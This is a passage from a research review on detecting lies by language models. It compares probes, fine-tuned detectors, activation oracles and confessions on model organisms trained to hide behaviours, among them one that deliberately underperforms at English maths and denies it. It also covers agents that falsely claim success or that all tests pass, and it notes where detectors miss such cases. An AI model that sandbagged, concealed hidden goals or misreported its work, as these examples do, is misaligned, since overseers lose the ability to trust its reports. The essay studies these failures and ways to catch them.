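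This control covers one model and one hidden behaviour. It also doesn't show what the fine-tuning changed. It might have made the denial more automatic, given the organism a weaker belief about the user than a prompt does, or moved the signal somewhere the probe wasn't applied.

The model organisms usually state the hidden belief in their reasoning just before they deny it. If that reasoning accurately records what they were computing, the detectors missed lies told while the contrary belief was active, so these results don't confirm that detectors fail on habitual falsehoods. A low score from one of these detectors is therefore poor evidence that a contrary belief was inactive. If the Apollo probe gave "All tests pass" a low score, we could not tell whether the agent had written the line out of habit or had lied in a way the probe does not detect.

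Cooney and colleagues found that all four detectors did better on prompted lies when the models were more capable, across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. They did not test whether this holds for trained lies. The wording of the follow-up question made little difference, with a median balanced accuracy of 0.82 for "did you lie?" and 0.79 for asking whether the answer was truthful. But a model that has just obeyed an instruction to lie can be expected to treat the two questions alike, and an agent that makes false reports out of habit may not.

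Cooney and colleagues also corrected an earlier result. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who introduced the Apollo probe, reported that it caught at least 96% of lies at a threshold meant to flag 1% of honest replies. Their method scores each reply by averaging the scores of its tokens (words or pieces of words), but their released code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across many replies. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold from the reply averages instead, the share of lies caught in a test with roleplay scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. The probe and the activations were unchanged, so the original figure had overstated how many lies the method would catch at a 1% false-alarm rate.

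### Training a model to recognise its own lies

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, tested whether a detector with more capacity than a probe would learn what different lies have in common. The researchers collected about 200,000 labelled replies in 12 settings where models had a reason to give a false answer, such as a user with a mistaken opinion or a threat to shut the model down if it played chess too well. They fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 3 to read a conversation and classify the reply as a lie or not.

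Fine-tuning raised the detectors' AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie covered in training. The detectors reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, barely better than the same model prompted without fine-tuning. Training on one setting where models denied an ability helped the detector recognise deliberately bad chess moves, but training on factual lies did not help it recognise lies told while playing a role. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the detectors learned the surface features of each setting.

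We would expect this if simple deceptions have separate mechanisms, as "All tests pass" and "You're right" may. But it is not strong evidence for that, because a detector can score well in fine-tuning by learning superficial patterns even if all the lies share a mechanism.

Hopkins and colleagues suggest that some of the lies in their data "may be reflexive, not strategic". When a user states an opinion, a model that has little confidence in its answer may change it because of how the user framed the question, without any aim to mislead. A detector trained on such cases might learn to recognise agreement. It could catch a habitual "You're right", but it would also flag sincere agreement, and its training would not help it detect a false test report.

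The labels were uncertain. The researchers first labelled replies by simple signs, such as whether a model's answer changed under pressure, and then had GPT-5 review the labels with full information about each case, which changed about 25% of them. In the group that tested whether models judge a text differently when it is presented as their own, 46% of the labels were unstable. Cooney and colleagues found a similar problem in an earlier collection of lies told under pressure to avoid helping with something harmful, where an automated check conflicted with 34% of the labels that marked a reply as a lie.

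A model can also make a false statement without holding a contrary belief. Hopkins and colleagues showed models a series of questions with a star beside the correct answer, then put the star beside a wrong one. Models often chose the starred answer and justified it by the content of the question, without mentioning the star. One model said that a graph was the best way to record the size, number and weight of fish, when the right answer was a chart. The researchers suggest that whatever produces the explanation may have no information about the star's effect. If so, no detector could find a belief that the explanation was false.

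Qwen3 235B got the best results, an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, with simple prompts and no fine-tuning, though it is much larger than the models the researchers fine-tuned. Models generally did better when asked whether another AI had lied than when asked about their own conduct. That suggests they were mostly judging the conversation as an outside reader would, not reporting on what had happened inside them. Such a detector might do well on the coding agent's report, since the failed run is in the log, but we could not use it to tell whether the agent had lied.

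### What *Telling FIBS* counts as belief

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, is more encouraging about probes. The study aimed to detect knowing falsehoods. A reply contains a knowing falsehood if the model believes that at least one statement in it is false, even if the statement is true and the model does not intend to deceive anyone.

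This is not necessarily a knowing lie, although it sounds like one. The researchers count a model as believing something if it meets any one of three criteria, none of which requires the belief to be active.

| Criterion | What it requires | How the coding agent could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual evidence | The conversation so far contains clear evidence for the belief | Its log shows a failed test |
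| Neutral elicitation | The model states the belief once researchers remove a pressure to say otherwise | It says the run failed when it has nothing to gain from reporting success |
| Belief instilled by training | The model did well on training data that it could master only by absorbing the belief | Its training taught it that a certain error message means a failed test |

Under the contextual criterion, an agent believes that a test failed if its log records the failure, whether or not it consulted the log when writing its report. The study therefore counts a habitual "All tests pass" as a knowing falsehood. This is a practical way to label many conversations, but a probe's success against these labels can't show that the agent's belief in the failure was active when it wrote the report.

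The researchers assembled 163,016 conversations to train their probes. Half contain a knowing falsehood, which usually contradicts something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact. Many conversations end with a follow-up question. For instance, a conversation from MASK might continue with "Did you answer accurately?" and the reply "Yes", which is false if the original answer was deceptive and true if it was honest.

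For most of the models tested, other models or the researchers had written all of these replies. The tested model had therefore made no decision to deceive that a probe could learn to recognise. The probe must have learned how the model's activations differ between reading true and false replies attributed to it, so the probe might also respond to a habitual false report such as "All tests pass" once the agent has read the line back.

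After the model's statement, Hollinsworth and colleagues often add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", fill in the answer once as "Yes" and once as "No", and compare the probe's scores. The probe may then be detecting that the added "Yes" is false. A high score shows that the model has the information to reject that "Yes", but not whether that information was active when the model made its original statement.

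### Falsehoods that the transcript cannot reveal

A probe could do well on contextual falsehoods by detecting contradictions in the text, which an ordinary fact-checker could also do. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore ran three tests in which the conversation alone doesn't show whether the model believes its statement is false.

In one experiment, the researchers asked multiple-choice questions and kept those that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten. They then told the model that the answer key marked a different option. Asked about the change from the Middle to the Upper Palaeolithic, Qwen3.5 397B had always chosen a growing variety of stone tools. After being told about the key, it wrote in its reasoning that its usual choice was a very strong candidate, then argued for the key's answer. The researchers removed the reasoning and asked the model whether it would have given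 the same answer without the key. On Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, their most powerful probe, the "axial probe", almost perfectly separated false "Yes" answers from true ones.

This is good evidence that probes can detect some falsehoods that no reader could identify from the visible text. But the reasoning in the example shows that the model knows its answer has changed, so the falsehood being tested is closer to a knowing lie than to a habit.

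Their test on political censorship, which reused the questions from Casademunt and colleagues, is more relevant to habits because some censored answers look like learned responses to a familiar kind of question. With a follow-up question, all their probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. If some of those answers were habitual, this suggests that a probe can still find something once a follow-up question directs the model back to its answer.

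However, the figure overstates how well the probes work. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared only the answers that a judge rated most deceptive or most truthful, which left out between 81% and 92% of each model's answers. The truthful answers also came from few questions, only two for one model, so differences in topic may have helped the probes. On the larger Qwen models, every probe did better with the follow-up question than without it. The question may have prompted the model to assess an answer it had given without assessing it, but the probes may also have done better because most of their training examples ended with such a question.

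### Eight organisms with something to hide

The remaining test used eight organisms built on Qwen 3.6 27B, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The researchers asked each organism about its own hidden behaviour and about behaviours it did not have, so the same kind of denial was a lie in the first case and honest in the second. They removed the reasoning and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?"

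They compared the axial probe with two other methods. Self-report measures how strongly the model leans towards saying that its answer was untruthful. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations without seeing the text that produced them. The table gives the AUROC for all three methods, and the share of lies the probe caught at a threshold chosen to flag at most 2% of honest denials.

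| Hidden behaviour | Axial probe | Self-report | Activation oracle | Lies the probe caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes a fictional cloud company to business customers | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 94% |
| Steers users away from harming animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 50% |
| Praises the work of Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Invents citations on AI safety | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 37% |
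| Promotes itself over other models | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 17% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 25% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 48% |
| Gets maths wrong in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 5% |

On five of the eight organisms, the probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997, which is a strong result for falsehoods that look exactly like honest answers. But a probe with a high AUROC can still miss many lies. The last column shows that at a threshold strict enough for everyday use, the probe missed more than half of the lies by most of the organisms. It also did no better overall than self-report, with a median AUROC of 0.908 compared with 0.913 for self-report.

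The organism that promotes a cloud company provides the best control. The researchers trained it to do this only when a line in the system prompt marks the user as a business customer. It recommended the company in 158 of 159 answers about graphics processors to business customers, and in none of its answers to free users. When it denies having a hidden goal, it is therefore lying to business customers but telling the truth to free users. The probe caught 94% of the lies and flagged only 2% of the true denials, even though the questions were about the same goal and the prompts differed by one line.

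For free users, the probe did not quite behave like a perfect lie detector. It still tended to score true denials of this goal above true denials of other goals, with an AUROC of 0.745. The subject of the question, or some trace of the training, probably also affected its scores.

These findings contradict those of Cooney and colleagues, who emphasise balanced accuracy at a fixed threshold, less than they seem to, because Hollinsworth and colleagues emphasise AUROC. On the seven shared organisms, the axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.94 and the earlier follow-up probe had 0.75. Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute about half of this difference to the type of probe, based on comparing the axial probe with simpler probes on the best layer. They did not separate the effects of the other changes, including the training data and the choice of control questions. They also left the reasoning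 in the conversation for this comparison, so the hidden behaviour was written out in the text the model had processed, which may have made the lies easier to detect.

None of this measures how well probes detect habitual false reports. Cooney and colleagues trained the seven organisms on reasoning that states the hidden belief, and Hollinsworth and colleagues then kept only the lies in which a monitor could find the hidden goal in the chain of thought. Both steps select for cases where the model appears to know that what it says is false, so a probe that catches all of them could still miss every habitual false report.

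Including only cases where the model knows the truth also leaves out sincere falsehoods. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) found that probes relying on internal conflict missed a model trained to regard its bad conduct as right. That model had a distorted belief rather than a habit of making false reports.

### The organism that denies underperforming at maths

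The organism at the bottom of the table gets maths problems wrong when the user writes in English but solves them normally in other languages. When a user asked, "Are you knowingly underperforming on math and hiding it from me?", it replied that it didn't intentionally underperform. The axial probe had an AUROC of 0.63 on such denials and caught 13 of 282 at the 2% threshold. The other three types of probe tested had AUROCs from 0.60 to 0.64.

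This may be the nearest existing test of the claim that lie detectors miss habitual falsehoods. The model organism demonstrably has the behaviour and gives practised denials of it, and the probes detect almost nothing. Whether this result supports the claim depends on why they detect so little.

The model's denial may be habitual. In many of its training examples, a question about its maths led to a particular piece of reasoning and then a denial, and the model may have learned to reproduce the whole sequence. Before the denial quoted above, it wrote that it was "indeed trained to underperform" on English maths questions and must not reveal this. Hollinsworth and colleagues point out that the gender organisms write "I know the user is male", whereas this model writes about what it was trained to do. It could have learned that sentence as a formula, without drawing on any knowledge of its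 own answers. If so, its reasoning is no better evidence of an active belief than "All tests pass" is evidence that the agent looked at the tests.

However, the denial is a habit in the full sense only if the organism also has a stored belief that it underperforms. Cooney and colleagues found that on nearly all new maths problems, it reasons about underperforming, which is some evidence that it has this belief. But it might do so only when given a maths problem, and have no general belief about its conduct that it could use at other times.

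In that case the denial may be sincere. The ordinary Qwen model presumably believes it is doing its best at maths, and the training might have changed the organism's behaviour but not this belief. Its answer would then be false but honest, and the probe would be right not to flag it. Hollinsworth and colleagues lean towards this view, arguing that the model does not necessarily believe in this context that it has the hidden goal, despite its training. In support, they note that this organism was also the hardest for the activation oracle, which caught only 18 of the 282 denials at the same threshold.

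The main evidence against sincerity is the organism's own reasoning, which contradicts the denial just before the organism writes it. The main measurement can't settle whether the denial was sincere, because the researchers removed the reasoning before the probe read the activations. The organism may have been clearly aware of the behaviour as it wrote the denial, but not when it processed the same conversation again without the reasoning. When the researchers left the reasoning in and read the denial without a follow-up question, the AUROC was still only 0.70. If the probe works properly on this organism, that is lower than we would expect had the organism registered what it had just written.

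The probe's low score on the maths organism is weak evidence that there was no signal. Given the same conversations, the activation oracle had an AUROC of 0.80, so the activations contained information that the probe failed to use. The oracle had an advantage, since it read all 64 layers at every position, while the probe read six layers over the last question and answer. But the probe also missed much of a clear signal in the gender organisms, scoring 0.83 and 0.81 at separating their lies from honest denials, where the oracle scored 0.98 and 0.99. Hollinsworth and colleagues also speculate that the maths organism's unusual wording, about its training instead of its conduct, may confuse the probe.

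One change raised the probe's AUROC from 0.63 to 0.93. Before asking about the hidden behaviour, they gave the organism a maths problem in English and left its wrong answer in the conversation, without the reasoning behind it. They conclude that their probes can detect false denials by all eight organisms, at least in some settings.

But all three explanations predict such a rise. If the denial is a habit, the wrong answer may have cued knowledge the organism already had. If the organism sincerely believed that it did its best, the wrong answer was new evidence that it did not. If the probe had missed a weak signal, the example may have strengthened that signal. The same change also raised the AUROC for the other seven organisms, including those with much better evidence of a contrary belief, so the rise does not show that the maths organism had lacked such a belief.

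The probe may also have been responding to something other than the denial. The organism had already given two answers when the researchers asked "Did you respond truthfully?", and a "Yes" would be false if it covered the wrong answer to the maths problem. The honest denials used for comparison followed ordinary answers to questions on other subjects, so the two sets of conversations differed in more than whether the denial was true. A simple control would be to ask the organism, after it gets a maths problem wrong, whether it invents citations, which it does not. If the probe also flagged that true denial, the wrong maths answer would be the likely cause.

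The oracle's better score makes it likely that probe failure explains part of the result. The evidence does not show whether the denials are habitual or sincere. To tell, researchers would need to test whether the organism uses the knowledge when nobody is asking about it. For example, a user who speaks English and Spanish could say she needs a reliable answer to a maths problem and ask which language to write it in. If the organism consistently recommended Spanish for maths but not for history, it would probably have a stored belief that its English maths is worse, and its denials would not be sincere.

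The next step would be to test whether the organism keeps denying the behaviour, as it might out of habit, when the user plainly knows about it, for example because she has pasted in its wrong English answer beside its correct Spanish one. Asking in Spanish whether it underperforms in English would tell researchers much less, because Cooney and colleagues trained it to admit the behaviour in that case, and the admission could be as automatic as the denial.

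## What the choice of label changes in practice

Suppose researchers test a lie detector on 100 false reports by coding agents. They know from other evidence that 40 are knowing lies, 40 are habitual false reports and 20 come from distorted beliefs. The detector flags 36 of the knowing lies, 4 of the habitual reports and 2 of the reports that come from distorted beliefs. Its detection rate depends on which of these groups the researchers count as lies.

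| What counts as a lie | Reports to catch | Reports caught | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing lies only | 40 | 36 | 90% |
| Knowing lies and habits | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| Every false report | 100 | 42 | 42% |

The definition therefore matters much more to someone choosing a detector than to a user who only needs to know whether the tests passed. Someone judging whether a model is honest needs to know why it made the false reports, and a single label for all of them hides that.

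### Validating lie detectors

The definition also affects the count of false alarms. Suppose the detector also flags 2 of 100 true reports, for a total of 44 flags. If only knowing lies count as lies, 36 of the 44 flags (82%) are correct. If every false report counts, 42 are correct (95%). The wider definition makes this detector look worse at finding lies but better at avoiding false alarms.

The choice of label can even change which of two detectors looks better. Suppose a second detector compares each report with the agent's log and catches 75% of the false ones, whatever their cause. Its detection rate is 75% under all three definitions. The first detector's rate is higher than that if only knowing lies count, but lower under the other two definitions.

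A combined rate also depends on the mix of lies and habits. If the 80 cases had been 70 lies and 10 habits, the first detector would have caught 64 of them, or 80% instead of 50%, even though its rate for each kind would be the same. Nobody knows the mix in real work reports, so a combined rate from a test is weak evidence of how well a detector would work in use.

Cooney and colleagues would leave plausibly reflexive behaviour out of tests of lie detectors, so that a detector of contrary beliefs is not penalised for missing beliefs that may not exist. They also point out a circularity. Proving that a model organism believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can test detectors only on lies that someone can already detect in some setting.

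One reason to keep habitual false reports in the test, under a separate label, is that developers will encounter them in use. A developer who knows only that the detector catches 90% of lies may assume that any report it doesn't flag is true. Stating separately that it catches 10% of habitual false reports would help prevent this mistake. The separate figure would also be useful for research. If a probe caught most habitual false reports, that would suggest either that the contrary belief is often active when the model makes them or that the probe detects something else.

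Nobody can yet sort false reports reliably. If 4 of the 40 supposed habits were knowing lies, they might be the 4 that the detector flagged, in which case it would have caught no habits. Researchers would therefore have to call the class "probable habits" and publish the evidence for each label. That still seems better than leaving the cases out of the test, because readers would then have no figure for them, and those who distrust the class can ignore its figure.

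Sometimes the choice of label makes little difference. Wang and colleagues asked models to classify their own statements in five settings and found an average AUROC of 0.82. One setting used the password-locked model, which Cooney and colleagues would probably exclude as reflexive. That model's AUROC was 0.87, so if the average included it, leaving it out would lower the average only to about 0.81.

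### Protecting users from false reports

When an airline's AI agent falsely tells a customer that it has processed her refund, she is missing the money whether or not the agent lied. An end-state check looks for the refund itself, using a program to compare the database after the agent has finished with the state it should be in. Because the check doesn't use information about the agent's beliefs, it works equally well whether a false report comes from a lie, a habit or a distorted belief.

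*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) used such checks to study "false success", where an agent claims to have completed a task but the database shows otherwise. In 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, agents failed 1,730 times and claimed success in 616 of those failures (35.6%). The share was nearly half for airline and retail tasks but 3% for telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the state.

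The low telecom figure may still be consistent with habit. An agent that reports success out of habit should do so whether or not the customer can check, but a customer who checks can also tell the agent that something is still wrong, which gives it a reason to keep working or admit that it failed. Advani treats the pattern as a hypothesis because it rests on one domain with 15 false successes.

A second collection of runs included agents that recorded "success" or "fail" in a database when they finished. Two of the four agent designs always recorded "success", so Advani left them out. A completely fixed habit could explain this, but so could the way the agents were built. The other two designs recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs where they gave a status. These agents used older models such as GPT-4o.

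The main drawback of an end-state check is that someone has to specify the correct result in advance. Benchmark designers do this for every task, but a user who asks for a bug fix usually can't. She can run the project's tests, which would expose a false "All tests pass", but passing tests wouldn't prove that the agent fixed her bug.

Without an end-state check, a developer might have another model read the conversation and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tried five judges, and none exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 at telling false success from real success, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished. A simple classifier based on the words in the conversation reached 0.83. When it flagged a tenth of conversations, it caught 72% of the false successes, but half of its flags were false alarms. Its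 AUROC fell to about 0.7 when it was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse.

The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer models may do better. FaithDetector, which uses a newer model, did better on coding reports, though it also checks claims one at a time. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) also found that a model judge could generally identify runs where the agent's tool calls did not support its claim of success.

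An end-state check can also miss false claims about how the agent worked. Advani reports that Cao and colleagues (2026) found breaches of procedure, such as skipping a required policy check, in 27% to 78% of the runs that a customer-service benchmark recorded as successes. An agent that skips the policy check may still give the customer the right refund while falsely reporting that it did the check. Reading files doesn't change them, so the end state doesn't show whether an agent read them. One agent that Smyth and colleagues tested said it had read a service's full source code, and only the log showed that it had accessed just 41 of the 100 files.

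A claim-to-evidence ledger links each claim in a report to the log entries or other records that support it. The table shows, for three claims, what the ledger could require and what could still go wrong.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What the evidence would not show |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass" | A run of the whole test suite after the last edit, with no failures | Whether the tests cover what the user asked for |
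| "I read all 240 proofs" | Log entries that return the text of every proof | Whether the agent checked each step |
| "Your refund has gone through" | A matching payment in the company's records | Whether the customer was entitled to it |

Programs can do part of the checking. *Provenance Before Prose* (2026), which deals with statistical reports, lets a claim into the ledger only if all the evidence it cites exists, and the writing starts after that. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) uses different checks for different claims. The program checks a claim that the agent used a tool by examining the cited entries, but it has to search every recorded call to check a claim that the agent did not use the tool.

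In the running example, the agent could not support "All tests pass" by citing its last test run, because that run failed. It might instead cite an earlier run that passed before it edited the code again. *Assay* (2026) addresses this by marking claims as stale when the code changes, and it can block a change to the project that lacks fresh, reviewed evidence. The cited command also has to be a real test of the code. A test case in *PCM* (2026), a system for messages between agents, rejects a claim because the logged command was "not a single test command". This rule is useful because a test command combined with another command can report success even when tests fail.

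Old test runs cause some false reports. In one example from *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in both trial cases, but it had never run the final version. All nine unsupported reports of this kind claimed completion, while the record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a reviewer with little time should check claims of success first.

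A ledger is only as reliable as its log. In supervised use, *Assay* signs its entries with a key that the agent never sees, so the agent cannot alter them unnoticed. But a signature does not prove that the log is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) works through a company's claim that a person approves every external email its agent sends. An email might be missing from the agent's own log, so the check also uses the log of the mail gateway that delivers the messages. Even then, the company has to narrow its claim to emails with attachments in one month, under one version of its policy.

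Narrower claims are more accurate but less reassuring. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent that tested a plugin against a stand-in should have reported only "Standalone initialization with a mock client completed in 19 ms." That test doesn't show whether the plugin works, which a user might reasonably want to know. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) gives no verdict when evidence is missing, even though this is less reassuring.

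The hardest step is deciding whether real evidence supports the claim. A program can confirm that a health check ran, but someone still has to notice that it checked the previous version of a service. FaithDetector missed some unfaithful claims, and Yang and colleagues say such checks should support human review, not replace it. *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (2026), which applies ledgers to written claims in general, also sends its results to the author for review.

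Ledgers might help prevent habitual false reports as well as catch them. An agent that has to cite a test run before it writes "All tests pass" has a reason to consult the log, a step the habit skips. The agent could learn to cite its latest run automatically, but the ledger's checks would then show if that run had failed.

### Judging whether a model is honest

Two agents can make the same number of false reports and differ greatly in honesty. One might correct itself as soon as anyone asks, while the other defends its story. A developer can get some evidence of which kind of agent a model is by having it review its report.

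OpenAI did so by training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write confessions. In each confession, the model goes through its instructions one by one and notes any doubts. A separate model scores the confession for honesty alone. That score has no effect on the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated.

The 4.4% rate of missed confessions seems to be a share of all the model's answers, not only of those that broke its instructions. If the model had broken its instructions in 20% of answers, it would have failed to confess to 22% of those violations.

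*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu et al., 2026) explains why training might favour honest confessions even if the judge is easy to fool. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so cheating earns more reward. It may also have a 50% chance of tricking the confession judge, but if its chance of proving that it cheated is higher, confessing earns more. In one experiment, OpenAI used the same weak judge for answers and confessions. The model learned to trick the judge with its answers, while its confessions became more accurate until it confessed to nearly every violation.

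That experiment shows how hard it is to tell what a model knew. A user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but some of the counts were wrong. In its reasoning beforehand, it had written that it should approximate and might not be exact, so it knew it had not verified the counts. In its confession, it concluded that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words, but it may have discovered this only by counting when asked. The confession could therefore combine a doubt the model had while writing the letter with an error it found only later.

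According to OpenAI, when the model failed to confess, it was almost always because it was confused, for example because it did not realise it had made a mistake. This suggests that confessions work well for knowing lies but badly for false reports caused by distorted beliefs. An agent that misreports out of habit will make the same admission as a liar if the confession request prompts it to check the log.

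Asking for the motive may not help either. In one test, the model's instructions gave it a reason to underperform by saying that developers would not release a model that scored above 50%. Barak and colleagues found that after training, the model often admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it did so to stay below the limit, which was the evidence that the wrong answers were deliberate.

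Wang and colleagues tried to make the original answers more honest by fine-tuning models on examples in which a model under pressure to deceive tells the truth or admits that an earlier answer was deceptive. In one example, a car-repair assistant admits that it was dishonest and potentially dangerous to tell a driver that a grinding noise from the brakes was normal. Across the five settings, the training raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt to be honest raised it to 65%.

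The training examples did not contain the facts the models were lying about, so the models must already have had that information. Fine-tuning on unrelated material, such as code, helped clearly less. The password-locked model recovered 58% of the mathematical performance it showed with the password. These results are good evidence of stored knowledge or ability. But the training also changes the model, so an honest answer afterwards doesn't show what was active when the earlier version gave a false one. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids changing the main model by training an honest persona in a separate set of weights, which stays off while the model writes its main answer. But the persona still gives its account afterwards, so it may also be making a fresh check.

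Some evidence suggests that much of the success comes from checking the statements afresh. When Wang and colleagues used an honesty-trained model to classify statements, the average AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.88. Classification worked better when they quoted the conversation as a transcript than when they asked a follow-up question within it. Telling the model that the assistant in the transcript was another copy of itself brought no improvement. If the model were retrieving information it already had when it answered, we might expect the follow-up question to work better, because it keeps the model in the original conversation.

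Barak and colleagues propose, but have not yet made, a useful comparison between a model's confessions about its own answers and its confessions about another model's answers. A model that did equally well on both would probably be judging the text. If it did better on its own answers, it might be using activations left over from writing them.

A stricter experiment would stop the coding agent from rereading the log. Researchers could block its access to everything before "All tests pass", leaving only the activations from that sentence, and then ask it whether the last run passed. If it answered "no" more often after failed runs than after successful ones, those activations must have contained some information about the result, though that information might not have influenced what the agent wrote.

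Admissions of failure can also be habits. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) used the same procedure 20 times to train a small Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. Across the runs, the model solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles but admitted between 25.7% and 90.3% of its failures. It had learned beforehand to put its admissions in a new paragraph. When the researchers inserted a paragraph break after a failed attempt, it admitted failure more often and more consistently. Adding a message that the answer was wrong did not make its reporting more consistent.

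In that format, the layout seems to have mattered more than evidence of failure. Feng and colleagues say they can't tell whether a model that didn't report an error had missed it or had noticed it and said nothing. Their models were mostly small, so the result may not apply to the most capable agents. But it shows that the rate at which a model admits failure can change greatly without a matching change in its ability to do the task.

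A high rate of admissions is therefore weak evidence of honesty unless the model also stands by its correct work. The password-locked model disowned 40% of its correct solutions as well as 77% of its wrong ones. If a coding agent disowned its work at the same rates and failed on a quarter of its jobs, about 61% of its admissions would be false.
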